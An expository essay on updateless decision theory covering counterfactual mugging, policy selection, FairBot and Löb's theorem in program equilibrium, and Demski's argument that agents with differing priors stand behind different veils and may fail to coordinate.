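# Policy selection and the veil of ignorance in updateless decision theory

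## How an updateless agent chooses a policy

In standard decision theory, an agent observes something, revises its probabilities, and takes the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Updateless decision theory (UDT) leaves out the revision. An updateless agent uses its prior, the probabilities it assigned before taking any observation into account, to find the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy is a rule that gives an act for each thing the agent might observe. The agent then does what the best policy prescribes for the observation it actually made.

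Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the web forum where most of the early work on the theory appeared. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), name the philosopher David Gauthier as a forerunner because he argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies. They also note that in 2010 another philosopher, Christopher Meacham, proposed a procedure similar to Dai's.

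### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A reliable predictor, by convention called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and if so gives the agent $1,000. Omega is honest, the agent understands the arrangement, and the game will never happen again. (Nesov's own version puts the request on tails and the prize at $10,000, which changes nothing important.)

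Before the toss, an agent would want to commit to paying if it could. The commitment loses $100 on heads and gains $1,000 on tails, so its expected value is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450, compared with $0 without it. Once the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this gives the tails world probability zero, so it sees only a loss of $100 and refuses to pay. Its preferences have not changed, yet it refuses to do what it would earlier have paid to be forced to do. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

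Nesov specifies that the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. Omega's prediction depends on whether the agent's way of making decisions leads it to pay on heads. An updateless agent still pays, because paying on heads is part of the policy that was best according to the prior.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is a fairly poor predictor. If Omega guesses right with probability q, a policy of paying is worth −50 + 500q and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − q), since Omega will sometimes reward a refuser by mistake. Paying is worth more when q is above 0.55.

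### The rule

For a policy π, the quantity the agent computes is

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

The sum runs over the possible worlds w. P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of w if the agent follows π. The policy with the largest sum is the ex ante optimal policy. The formula doesn't include the agent's actual observation, which the agent uses only afterward to look up the act that the optimal policy assigns to it.

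A policy's instruction for heads can affect the utility of a world where the coin landed tails. Dai's setup makes this connection explicit by treating the world as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine, possibly in several places. Choosing an output settles what all those calls return and what any accurate prediction of them returns. His version of the mugging is a program a few lines long in which the agent starts with $100 and the prize is Nesov's $10,000. If the procedure returns "give $100" on heads, the final balance is $0 in the heads world and $10,100 in the tails world, an average of $5,050. If it returns anything else, the balance is $100 in both worlds. Giving therefore yields $4,950 more on average, the figure Nesov had calculated.

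The name "updateless" is slightly misleading, because the agent does respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw an agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic score rewards accurate forecasts. The policy with the best average score, judged before any draws, is to report the share of red balls among those remaining: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red, 3/8 after two. Bayesian updating gives the same answers, but the updateless agent reaches them by choosing in advance how its forecasts should depend on what it sees. Soares and Fallenstein generalise this into an argument for the approach. They point out that an agent that selects policies can always select the one that mimics updating, whereas the best policy is sometimes one that an updating agent cannot mimic.

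However, the policy this rule recommends depends heavily on the prior. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who rewards exactly those agents that would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and No-mega's reward is also $1,000, then paying Omega is worth $450(1 − p) and refusing is worth $1,000p. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. Two updateless agents who disagree about p can therefore adopt opposite policies without either miscalculating.

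*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that the scheme works when the prior already contains every possibility the agent will later need to consider. But real agents think of new possibilities as they go, and their earlier selves may not have known enough to decide for them. A related difficulty is logical uncertainty, where an agent is unsure what its own calculations would show if it carried them further.

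### Single acts and whole policies

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, did not quite follow the rule above. When a UDT 1.0 agent receives an observation, it compares the acts available at that point. For each act, it uses the prior to calculate the expected utility if its decision procedure returns that act on that observation, then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Dai had assumed that choosing each act this way would produce the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found a case where it might not.

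Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same.

To evaluate A, the copy that sees "1" needs to know what choosing A implies about the other copy's choice. A and B are both worth nothing if the copies always match, and both worth $10 if they always differ. Either way, the copy is indifferent and might as well say A. But the copy that sees "2" can reason the same way and also say A, and then they get nothing. Neither assumption determines which copy should say A and which should say B. A UDT 1.0 agent might still succeed if it happened to start out convinced that copy 2 says B, but nothing in the procedure gives it that conviction.

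UDT 1.1 fixes this by comparing whole policies. The four policies here are: both copies say A; both say B; copy 1 says A and copy 2 says B; copy 1 says B and copy 2 says A. The last two are worth $10 to each copy, and the first two are worth nothing. Each copy compares the policies without using its number and breaks the tie between the two good ones with the rule in its code. Both copies run the same code, so they choose the same policy. Each copy then uses its number to look up its letter in that policy.

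McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalises the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. In both versions the agent has a "mathematical intuition", a function M that gives probabilities for how the world programs will run. In UDT 1.0, M takes an input X, an output Y and a possible history E, and the agent chooses the output Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E). In UDT 1.1, M takes a complete input-output mapping f and a history E, and the agent chooses the mapping f that maximises Σ M(f, E) U(E). This calculation doesn't depend on which input the agent receives, so the agent needs to do it only once. From here on, "UDT" means UDT 1.1 unless a version is named.

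UDT 1.0 can fail even when every copy of the agent should act the same way. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that sees the result of a coin flip and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the opposite result, chooses differently. If its prior makes it expect the simulation to choose $10, a UDT 1.0 agent will choose $10 too. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies directly and always takes the $20.

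Comparing whole policies is not enough if the agent still updates on what it observes. Suppose an agent in the mugging sees heads and then evaluates every policy using its updated probabilities. Each policy that pays on heads now looks $100 worse than its counterpart that refuses, so the agent refuses as before. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) finds in a formal setting that, to act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent has to both choose its decision rule instead of its single decision and stop conditioning on its observations.

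### Is it rational to follow the policy?

The case for paying is perhaps clearest in a symmetric version of the mugging. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $1,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that regards its behaviour on the other result as irrelevant to its present choice keeps its $100 and gets no prize either way. An updateless agent ends up $900 richer on either result, so we can see that it does better without averaging over worlds.

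Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that it settles the matter. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One of his cases is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds a million dollars if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still holds that taking both is rational, because the agent gets $1,000 more that way whatever the boxes contain, and that the predictor simply rewards irrational people.

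William MacAskill devised a harsher case, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* restates. An agent sees a live bomb in the left-hand box, and taking the right-hand box means spending a few hours cleaning up glitter. The predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there only because it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. Under the prior, a policy of always going left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of going right almost certainly leads to an afternoon of cleaning. If the agent would accept that risk to save the afternoon, the updateless choice is to take the left-hand box even though it can see the bomb.

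The post suggests reading updatelessness as a theory of which commitments to make, and conceding the word "rational" to its opponents. One can then agree that the agent facing the bomb does something terrible for itself, and also that it would have wanted, beforehand, to be an agent that does this. The writer doesn't prefer this framing, and thinks the updateless camp is closer to right. Both readings recommend the same acts, so the choice between them makes little difference to whether updateless agents can agree with each other. That depends on which policy each agent's prior picks out.

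### Why one agent's possible selves agree

Counterfactual mugging can be described as a transfer between two people. The agent in the heads world gives up $100 so that the agent in the tails world can have $1,000. If each cared only about its own world, the first would have no reason to pay. Under updateless reasoning, the first agent pays because both evaluate policies by the same sum, with the same probabilities and utilities. They could choose different policies only if several tied for best, and because they run identical code, they break ties the same way.

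The two selves' agreement on a policy depends on their shared prior. Suppose the self in the heads world judged policies by a prior that gave heads a 95% chance. It would value paying at 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 1,000 = −$45, so it would refuse even if it were updateless. The self in the tails world, still using even odds, would want it to pay.

This isn't much of a worry for a single agent. The two selves were once one agent with one set of probabilities, and each contains a record of those probabilities. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, describes the agent as coordinating with itself by stepping behind a veil of ignorance, a standpoint that deliberately leaves out some facts, in this case the agent's own observations. Demski thinks it very reasonable to assume that the selves of one agent have a common prior, but different agents may not have one.

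The later selves also keep the values of the original agent, which cared about both worlds in proportion to their probability before it knew how the coin would land. UDT doesn't make these selves unselfish, but unlike two strangers, they share those original values.

### Several agents: games and bargains

UDT began as a theory for one decision-maker. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010), an early exposition, says this directly. It says the agent should treat any other players in a problem as robots, working out what they will do from their programming without asking what would be rational from their point of view. When the other players are also choosing policies, describing the problem requires some vocabulary from game theory.

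A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for one player without being worse for another. An equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

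This trouble disappears if all the players have the same utility function. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* observes that in any such game, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium that gives all the players the highest expected utility they could have. The two numbered copies are an example. The result does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its players value the same outcome differently.

An equilibrium may also depend on a threat. In the wiki's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Bob believes her, he doesn't steal, and neither has reason to change strategy. Standard game theory rules out this equilibrium because once Bob had stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave Alice worse off. An updateless Alice can keep the threat in her policy. If Bob is unlikely to steal from someone who follows through, she will rarely have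 to carry it out, and the policy can be worthwhile.

That kind of firmness is valuable in the game of Chicken, where each player wants to dare while the other swerves. Suppose a player who dares against a swerver gets 3 and the swerver gets 1, both get 2 if both swerve, and both get 0 if both dare. In two of the game's equilibria, one player always dares and the other always swerves, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which they dare. In the third, each player dares half the time, so they crash in one round out of four and average 1.5 each, less than they would get by both swerving. Every outcome except the crash is Pareto optimal, so recommending a Pareto optimal outcome doesn't determine who should swerve.

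Bargaining theory deals with choices like this, where the parties gain by agreeing but want different agreements. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. Suppose two people can divide $100, value money in proportion to its amount, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The product is largest at $50 each. If the first person would instead get $20 without a deal, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), where x is the first person's share, and the split moves to $60 and $40. The extra $10 comes entirely from the change in the disagreement point, so each side has a motive to influence that point before the bargaining starts.

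## The case that updateless agents can coordinate with one another

One reason to hope that updateless agents will coordinate with one another is that such an agent can keep a promise even when doing so has come to be against its interests. Two other reasons are that agents that reason alike tend to choose alike, and that programs that can read one another's code can check what kind of program the other is before they cooperate.

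### Rewarding the other player

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose Bob moves first, Alice sees his move, and Bob can predict how she will respond. If Alice updates, she defects whatever Bob does, because defecting gets her 3 instead of 2 if he cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if he defected. Bob expects this and defects too. If Alice is updateless, she can adopt the policy of copying Bob's move. Bob then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates, and Alice follows her policy and cooperates too.

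*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* lists this power to give others an incentive among the early reasons for hope. But Alice doesn't have to use it generously. If her policy is to repay cooperation only 60% of the time, Bob expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from cooperating, which is still more than 1. Alice expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

The argument also depends on Bob taking Alice's policy as given and choosing the best response to it. If Bob is updateless as well, he would rather choose a policy for Alice to react to. Demski grants that an updateless agent has an advantage over updateful ones, but two updateless agents have to decide "at the same time", so neither can respond to the other.

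### Agents that choose alike

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's later version of the argument. Each player can reason that the other is very like him and faces the same situation, so they will make the same choice, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

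UDT also prescribes cooperation between exact copies, since a policy of cooperating is worth 2 and a policy of defecting is worth 1. If the agents are only similar, the better policy depends on how strongly their choices are correlated. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates if this one does, and q the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better only if p exceeds q by more than one half. An agent that expects the other to match its choice 90% of the time should therefore cooperate, since p − q is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but at 70% it should defect, since p − q is only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

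It is unclear how often real agents meet that condition. Barasz and colleagues describe Hofstadter's view, that similar mental abilities are enough, as controversial "to say the least". In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld, who studies these games at Carnegie Mellon University, says it is easy to imagine two copies of one program playing each other but hard to say how similar even two brothers are. Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently. He compared a player who can't to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play was correct.

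Two agents that both run UDT are not copies in the required sense, either, since their priors and utility functions may differ.

### Programs that read each other

Binmore also suggested that if the players are computing machines, they could exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. Later researchers developed a version in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

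The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1. But as Oesterheld points out to Filan, one extra space in one program makes them defect against each other. So does writing the same rule in reverse order in one program (if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate). Players who haven't talked beforehand are unlikely to write identical code.

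A natural repair is to run the other program and copy its move. Unfortunately, two programs that do this call each other forever.

FairBot, the program at the centre of Barasz and colleagues' paper, instead cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so at first sight mutual defection seems as consistent with their rules as mutual cooperation.

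### Why two FairBots cooperate

They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P, where □P means "there is a proof of P", then it can prove P. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P itself.

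Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The argument then runs:

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, so □B → A. Likewise □A → B. Both follow from the programs' code, and Peano arithmetic can prove them.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" could extract a proof of A and a proof of B. Those are the proofs the two FairBots are looking for, so both would cooperate. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
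3. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P. So Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and cooperates.

Step 2 doesn't assume that the FairBots cooperate. It describes what they would do if a proof existed, and Löb's theorem supplies the proof.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". If the system proves L, it can also prove that L is provable, and these together give P. The system can formalize this reasoning, so it proves that if L is provable, then P is provable. By assumption, it also proves that if P is provable, then P is true. It therefore proves that if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. Since the system proves L, it also proves P by the first step.

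Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself. Unlike two CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even when their code, programming languages and proof systems differ, provided both systems can prove what the argument needs. Barasz and colleagues built a stricter program, PrudentBot, because FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, when it would gain more by defecting. PrudentBot also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program defects against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

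The result depends on which outcome the programs try to prove. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in the code of two such programs also swaps their moves. Making this swap in two FairBots with a large enough limit on proof length produces two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove the other defects. These programs defect against each other, although their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. When one of these programs plays against FairBot with the same limit, it cooperates and FairBot defects.

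The original FairBot may have to search forever for a proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch avoids this by having FairBot examine only proofs up to a fixed length. Two FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if unequal, and defect if the limits are too small for them to complete any proof. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the cooperation result in Lean, a computer proof checker. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists how large the limit must be as an open problem and asks whether it grows only polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions.

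Levine also describes a way to fix the simpler idea of running the other program. Each program has a small chance of acting without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. With a 5% chance at each level, the chain averages about 20 levels.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Soto

FairBot's move depends on what it learns about the other program. An updateless agent can also respond to what it learns, as the urn example showed, but how much this helps the agent is disputed. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) challenges the idea that superintelligent AIs will avoid certain problems simply by being updateless. In places, Soto describes an updateless agent as afraid of learning more.

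Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying under the post, said he didn't recognise updatelessness in that picture. On his account, an updateless agent learns freely and responds to each piece of information as its past self would have wanted. Learning therefore can't turn it against its past self or its counterfactual selves, and it never needs to stay ignorant. He allowed an exception for cases where another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something, though that agent would have to lose some value of its own by doing so.

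Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn and said that the picture was a simplification. He worries about how an agent chooses which information to act on. An agent that lets its acts depend on what it learns about others can respond well to them, but doing so can also let them exploit it. The agent has to settle this trade-off using its prior.

Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier (3 and 1 if only one player dares, 2 each if both swerve, 0 each if both dare), shows why the exception may not be enough. If Alice's policy is to give way, a bully who commits to daring gains when she learns of the commitment. Yudkowsky's answer would presumably be that Alice should have a better policy. Suppose that a share c of her opponents dare whatever she does. The rest dare only if they predict that she will give way, and otherwise both players swerve. A policy of giving way earns her 1 every time.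 A policy of never giving way earns her 0 from the stubborn opponents and 2 from the others. That averages 2(1 − c), which is more than 1 only if c is below one half. So she can learn about her opponents without regret, as judged by her prior. Whether she then crashes into another updateless agent depends on the value of c in her prior and on the other agent's prior.

### Open-source Chicken

Another commenter in the same discussion proposed a way for programs to avoid the crash. Alice and Bob each write a program to play Chicken, and each program can read the other. The programs first attempt a handshake like FairBot's, but on a joint policy, which is a plan for both players' moves. They look for the joint policy that is best by some standard of the two players' shared benefit. For example, a fair coin could decide who dares and who swerves. With the payoffs above, this gives each player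 2 on average, as much as if both swerved, and neither has a reason to depart from the plan after the coin lands.

If the handshake fails, each program falls back on a policy that makes refusal unprofitable. Alice's program does as well as it can for her while holding Bob's expected payoff slightly below what he would have got under the joint policy she thinks best. Suppose she thinks each should get 2, and Bob's program always dares. If hers dares 37% of the time, Bob averages about 1.9, less than the 2 he would have got by cooperating with her plan. Alice averages about 0.63, when she could have had 1 by always swerving. The commenter accepts this loss because, if Alice's program always gave way to a known commitment, Bob's best reply would be to write a program that always dares and to make that as obvious as possible.

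The handshake succeeds only if the two programs use compatible standards for what is best for both. Suppose Bob's program favours a weighted coin that lets him dare three times in four, for an average payoff of 2.5 to him and 1.5 to Alice. Alice's program then keeps his payoff below 2, and his program keeps hers below 1.5, so each would have done better by accepting the other's terms. In his reply, Soto asked why Alice should expect Bob to accept her notion of fairness, when he could instead punish any notion too far from his own. He agreed that the handshake would work among agents whose priors made them confident enough that the others would do their part.

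The LessWrong post *social choice theory and logical handshakes* states the idea for any number of programs. Each has a rule for ranking outcomes by how good they are for the group. Programs that can see they share a rule check that the others will carry out their parts of the top-ranked joint policy, and then carry out their own. If the check fails, they can fall back on a Nash equilibrium that their rule ranks highly. If two joint policies tie for first place, the programs also need to break the tie in the same way. If A and B each have two moves and share a rule that C doesn't, they can still act as a single player with four joint moves. The post doesn't explain why agents with conflicting interests would adopt the same rule.

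### What the handshakes assume

In 2019 Demski judged that the known models of handshakes were "limited to special cases or unrealistic assumptions". Critch had already removed the need for unlimited proof search, but the assumption that agents exchange source code is harder to drop. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that get only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the first player likes. Then the pure equilibria of the program game lead to exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

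Even with full access to the code, proofs may be hard to find. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that no general method can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Oesterheld similarly questions which programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan suggests reading the theorem as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, even if those beliefs aren't proofs, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem still holds for them. Neither he nor Oesterheld claims to know that it does. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet".

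FairBot also follows a fixed rule and doesn't calculate expected utility, so its success doesn't directly count as one for UDT. In the discussion under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one commenter wrote down a version of UDT that comes closer, which takes the act for which it can prove the highest guaranteed utility. Against itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can prove that if it cooperates, its copy does too, so it gets at least the payoff of mutual cooperation. But another commenter described how a human could beat it at Chicken. If he expects the program to work out that he won't swerve, he can keep driving straight, and the program swerves.

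Demski has a more basic objection, about how the proofs work. One can calculate what FairBot and similar programs do by working through a series of imaginary rounds, in which □P is true if P has held in every earlier round. No rounds come before the first, so □P is true there. Two FairBots therefore cooperate in the first round, and since each has cooperated so far, they cooperate in every later round. Against an unconditional defector, FairBot cooperates once and then always defects. This is Grim Trigger, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates until the other defects and never cooperates again. The same calculation explains why the trusting programs that look for proof of defection fail. In the first round that proof counts as found, so both programs defect then and in every later round.

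Demski takes this to suggest that agents need to learn about each other to coordinate, even if what they learn is only the result of a calculation. UDT, by contrast, asks an agent to choose its policy before it observes anything. He offers this comparison as an intuition that is far from a proof. The FairBot theorem still holds, and an agent could ignore all its observations of the world and still run the proof search. But the comparison weakens FairBot as evidence that agents can coordinate without first finding out how the others reason.

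Repeated games also have far too many equilibria. According to results called folk theorems, players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than if the others punished them. Program games have the same property. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, much like the deal Alice offered Bob. Barasz and colleagues say that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining, but give no insight into how to solve it. They find it easier to imagine two agents with each other's code cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma than three agents agreeing on how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the split.

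## The case that each agent stands behind its own veil

Demski's explanation of why UDT works for a single agent is also his reason for doubting that it works for several. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* he writes that UDT tries to coordinate with itself by stepping behind a veil, and that "in doing so, it fails to coordinate with others". The argument can be laid out in four steps:

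1. An updateless agent chooses its policy from behind a veil that hides everything it has observed. It has only its prior and its values to go on.
2. The possible selves of one agent choose the same policy from there because they share a prior.
3. Nothing guarantees that two different agents share a prior, so each may be behind a different veil.
4. Neither agent can check, because whatever it has learned about the other is among the facts its own veil hides.

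If all four steps hold, two agents can both follow UDT without error and still end up with policies that don't fit together.

The third step is to reject the common prior assumption that all agents start from the same prior and differ only in what they have observed. Demski thinks this assumption is a good approximation in practice, because people have all spent years learning about the same world. But that shared experience is a reason to expect similar present beliefs rather than similar priors. An agent that steps behind the veil sets aside the experience that made its beliefs resemble other people's, and its remaining beliefs may be quite different from theirs.

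The fourth step is easy to overstate because, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Soto, an updateless agent can look at whatever it likes. Alice could adopt the policy of inspecting Bob's prior and cooperating if it matches hers. But she has to judge that policy from behind her own veil, without using anything she learns from the inspection, and its value depends on how she expects Bob to behave towards someone who inspects him.

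Demski compares this to a group of people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper at the same time, without seeing what the others write. Agents that follow other decision theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can at least base their guesses on how others have behaved in the past. Demski thinks UDT gives up this advantage.

Demski also intends the argument to count against moral theories that ask people to choose principles from behind a veil that hides which position in society they will occupy. These theories assume that everyone is behind the same veil. He asks how people who have set aside what they know could all construct the same one.

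One commenter under the post went further and argued that UDT 1.1 isn't well defined in some settings with several agents. It needs a prior over everything that might happen, and an agent can't hold such a prior if its environment is bigger than it is, for example because the environment contains a full simulation of it. Demski's argument works even if every agent has a complete prior, as long as the priors differ.

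### A joint counterfactual mugging

Suppose Omega tosses one coin for Alice and Bob together. If it lands heads, Omega asks each of them for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives each of them $1,000, but only if it predicts that both would have paid on heads. Alice and Bob each care only about their own money, and they can't talk to each other.

Alice's prior gives tails a probability of 0.5, so she values the joint policy in which both pay at $450, the same as paying in the original mugging. Bob's prior gives tails a probability of 0.05, so he values it at −$45. Alice therefore wants them both to pay and Bob doesn't, even though their payoffs are identical and neither has miscalculated.

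If t is the probability of tails, the joint policy is worth 1,100t − 100, which is positive when t is above 1/11, or about 9%. Two agents whose priors are both above 1/11 will agree to pay, even if one assigns tails a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.2. Different priors lead to different policies only when they fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

Alice's choice also depends on what she expects of Bob. If she assigns probability r to his having a policy of paying, then paying is worth 500r − 50 dollars to her, so she pays if r is above 10%. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to pay or refuse, but his policy is in fact to refuse. She values paying at $200 and hands over her $100 on heads, but given Bob's policy, her bet is worth −$50 by her own odds on the coin.

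Suppose the coin lands heads and both of them see it. If Alice and Bob update, they both give heads a probability of 1, so both refuse. If they are updateless, they also agree that the coin landed heads, but Alice still judges policies by a prior of 0.5 and Bob by a prior of 0.05. Showing them the coin again won't remove this difference, because evidence never changes the priors they use to judge policies. Demski makes the general point in the discussion under a later post, *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. An updating agent can rely on evidence to reduce the influence of a bad hypothesis, but for UDT "only the prior probability matters".

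The two updateful agents agree but still do badly, because they agree to refuse. Had the coin landed tails, neither would have received anything, and by Alice's prior, refusing costs each of them $450 on average.

The example also requires Bob's 0.05 to already take into account everything the heads and tails worlds have in common. Suppose that, before the game, he and Alice both watched the same coin land tails in about half of a thousand tosses. A policy can make the agent's choice depend on such a record. The record is the same whichever way the next toss goes, so choosing the best policy means weighing the $100 against the $1,000 using the probability of tails given the record, as an updating agent would. Unless Bob's prior was extremely resistant to evidence, he and Alice would now both want to pay. An updateless agent can therefore learn from experience here, and Demski's claim that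 it lacks this advantage is too strong in general. The claim is more convincing when the evidence is about another agent, because that agent's behavior may depend on how one's policy would respond to it.

Discussions of counterfactual mugging usually don't address where the agent's prior comes from. We stipulate that the coin is fair and assume that the agent's prior gives heads a probability of one half. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* questions this assumption by asking how the agent came to have the correct prior. In a problem with two agents, the assumption also gives both of them the same prior about the coin.

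### Chicken without looking

A second illustration is Chicken, where Alice and Bob have to predict each other, rather than disagreeing about a coin as they do in the mugging. Suppose that each player loses 10 in a crash. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gains 1 and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, both get 0. These payoffs differ from those used earlier, to make the crash much worse than giving way. Both players choose simultaneously, and neither sees the other's policy.

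If Alice assigns probability d to Bob daring, then daring is worth −10d + (1 − d) = 1 − 11d to her, and swerving is worth −d. Daring is better if d is less than 1/10. Suppose Alice and Bob each start out assigning a 5% chance to the other daring. Daring then looks worth 0.45 and swerving −0.05, so both dare, and each loses 10.

If both had started at 20%, both would have swerved. If Alice had started at 5% and Bob at 20%, she would have dared and he would have swerved. In each case, both players reason correctly about the prior, and neither uses any evidence about the other.

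In the case where Alice and Bob crash, each holds the same opinion about the other, so similar priors are not enough to keep them safe. Their priors must also be right about what agents with such priors do. If such agents all believe that agents like them dare 5% of the time, they will dare every time. This calculation assumes that Alice treats Bob's choice as independent of hers. Exact copies who knew they were copies would compare −10 for both daring with 0 for both swerving, and would swerve.

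It is hard to say what would make 5% an unreasonable number. Kadane and Larkey, whose papers *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* discusses, held that a player should maximise expected utility given the probabilities it assigns to the other players' moves. They observed that no standard of Bayesian rationality specifies how to arrive at those probabilities. In their view, what the other players want, what they believe and whether they are rational are empirical questions, so a player should use all the empirical information it has. An updateless agent can follow this advice only indirectly, by using its prior to find that a policy of responding to such information is a good one. But in Chicken, a policy of responding to the other player is one that the other player can exploit.

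### Many equilibria and no way to choose

This version of Chicken still has three equilibria, but in the one where both players randomise, each now dares one time in ten and loses 0.1 on average. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but this condition doesn't determine how players reach an equilibrium or which one they should expect. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

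The problem arises even when nobody's interests conflict. Two drivers on an otherwise empty road both want to keep to the same side and don't care which. If Alice's prior is that people keep left and Bob's is that they keep right, and each follows the policy that looks best, they will get in each other's way. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013), a paper on planning by cooperative agents, states that Nash equilibria "do not solve the coordination problem". It has the agents learn conventions instead. Agents that can work out the long-term value of coordinated plans, and can coordinate in each situation as it arises, will carry out an optimal plan for the whole sequence. An updateless agent, however, has to settle on its whole policy at once, without taking any particular convention as given.

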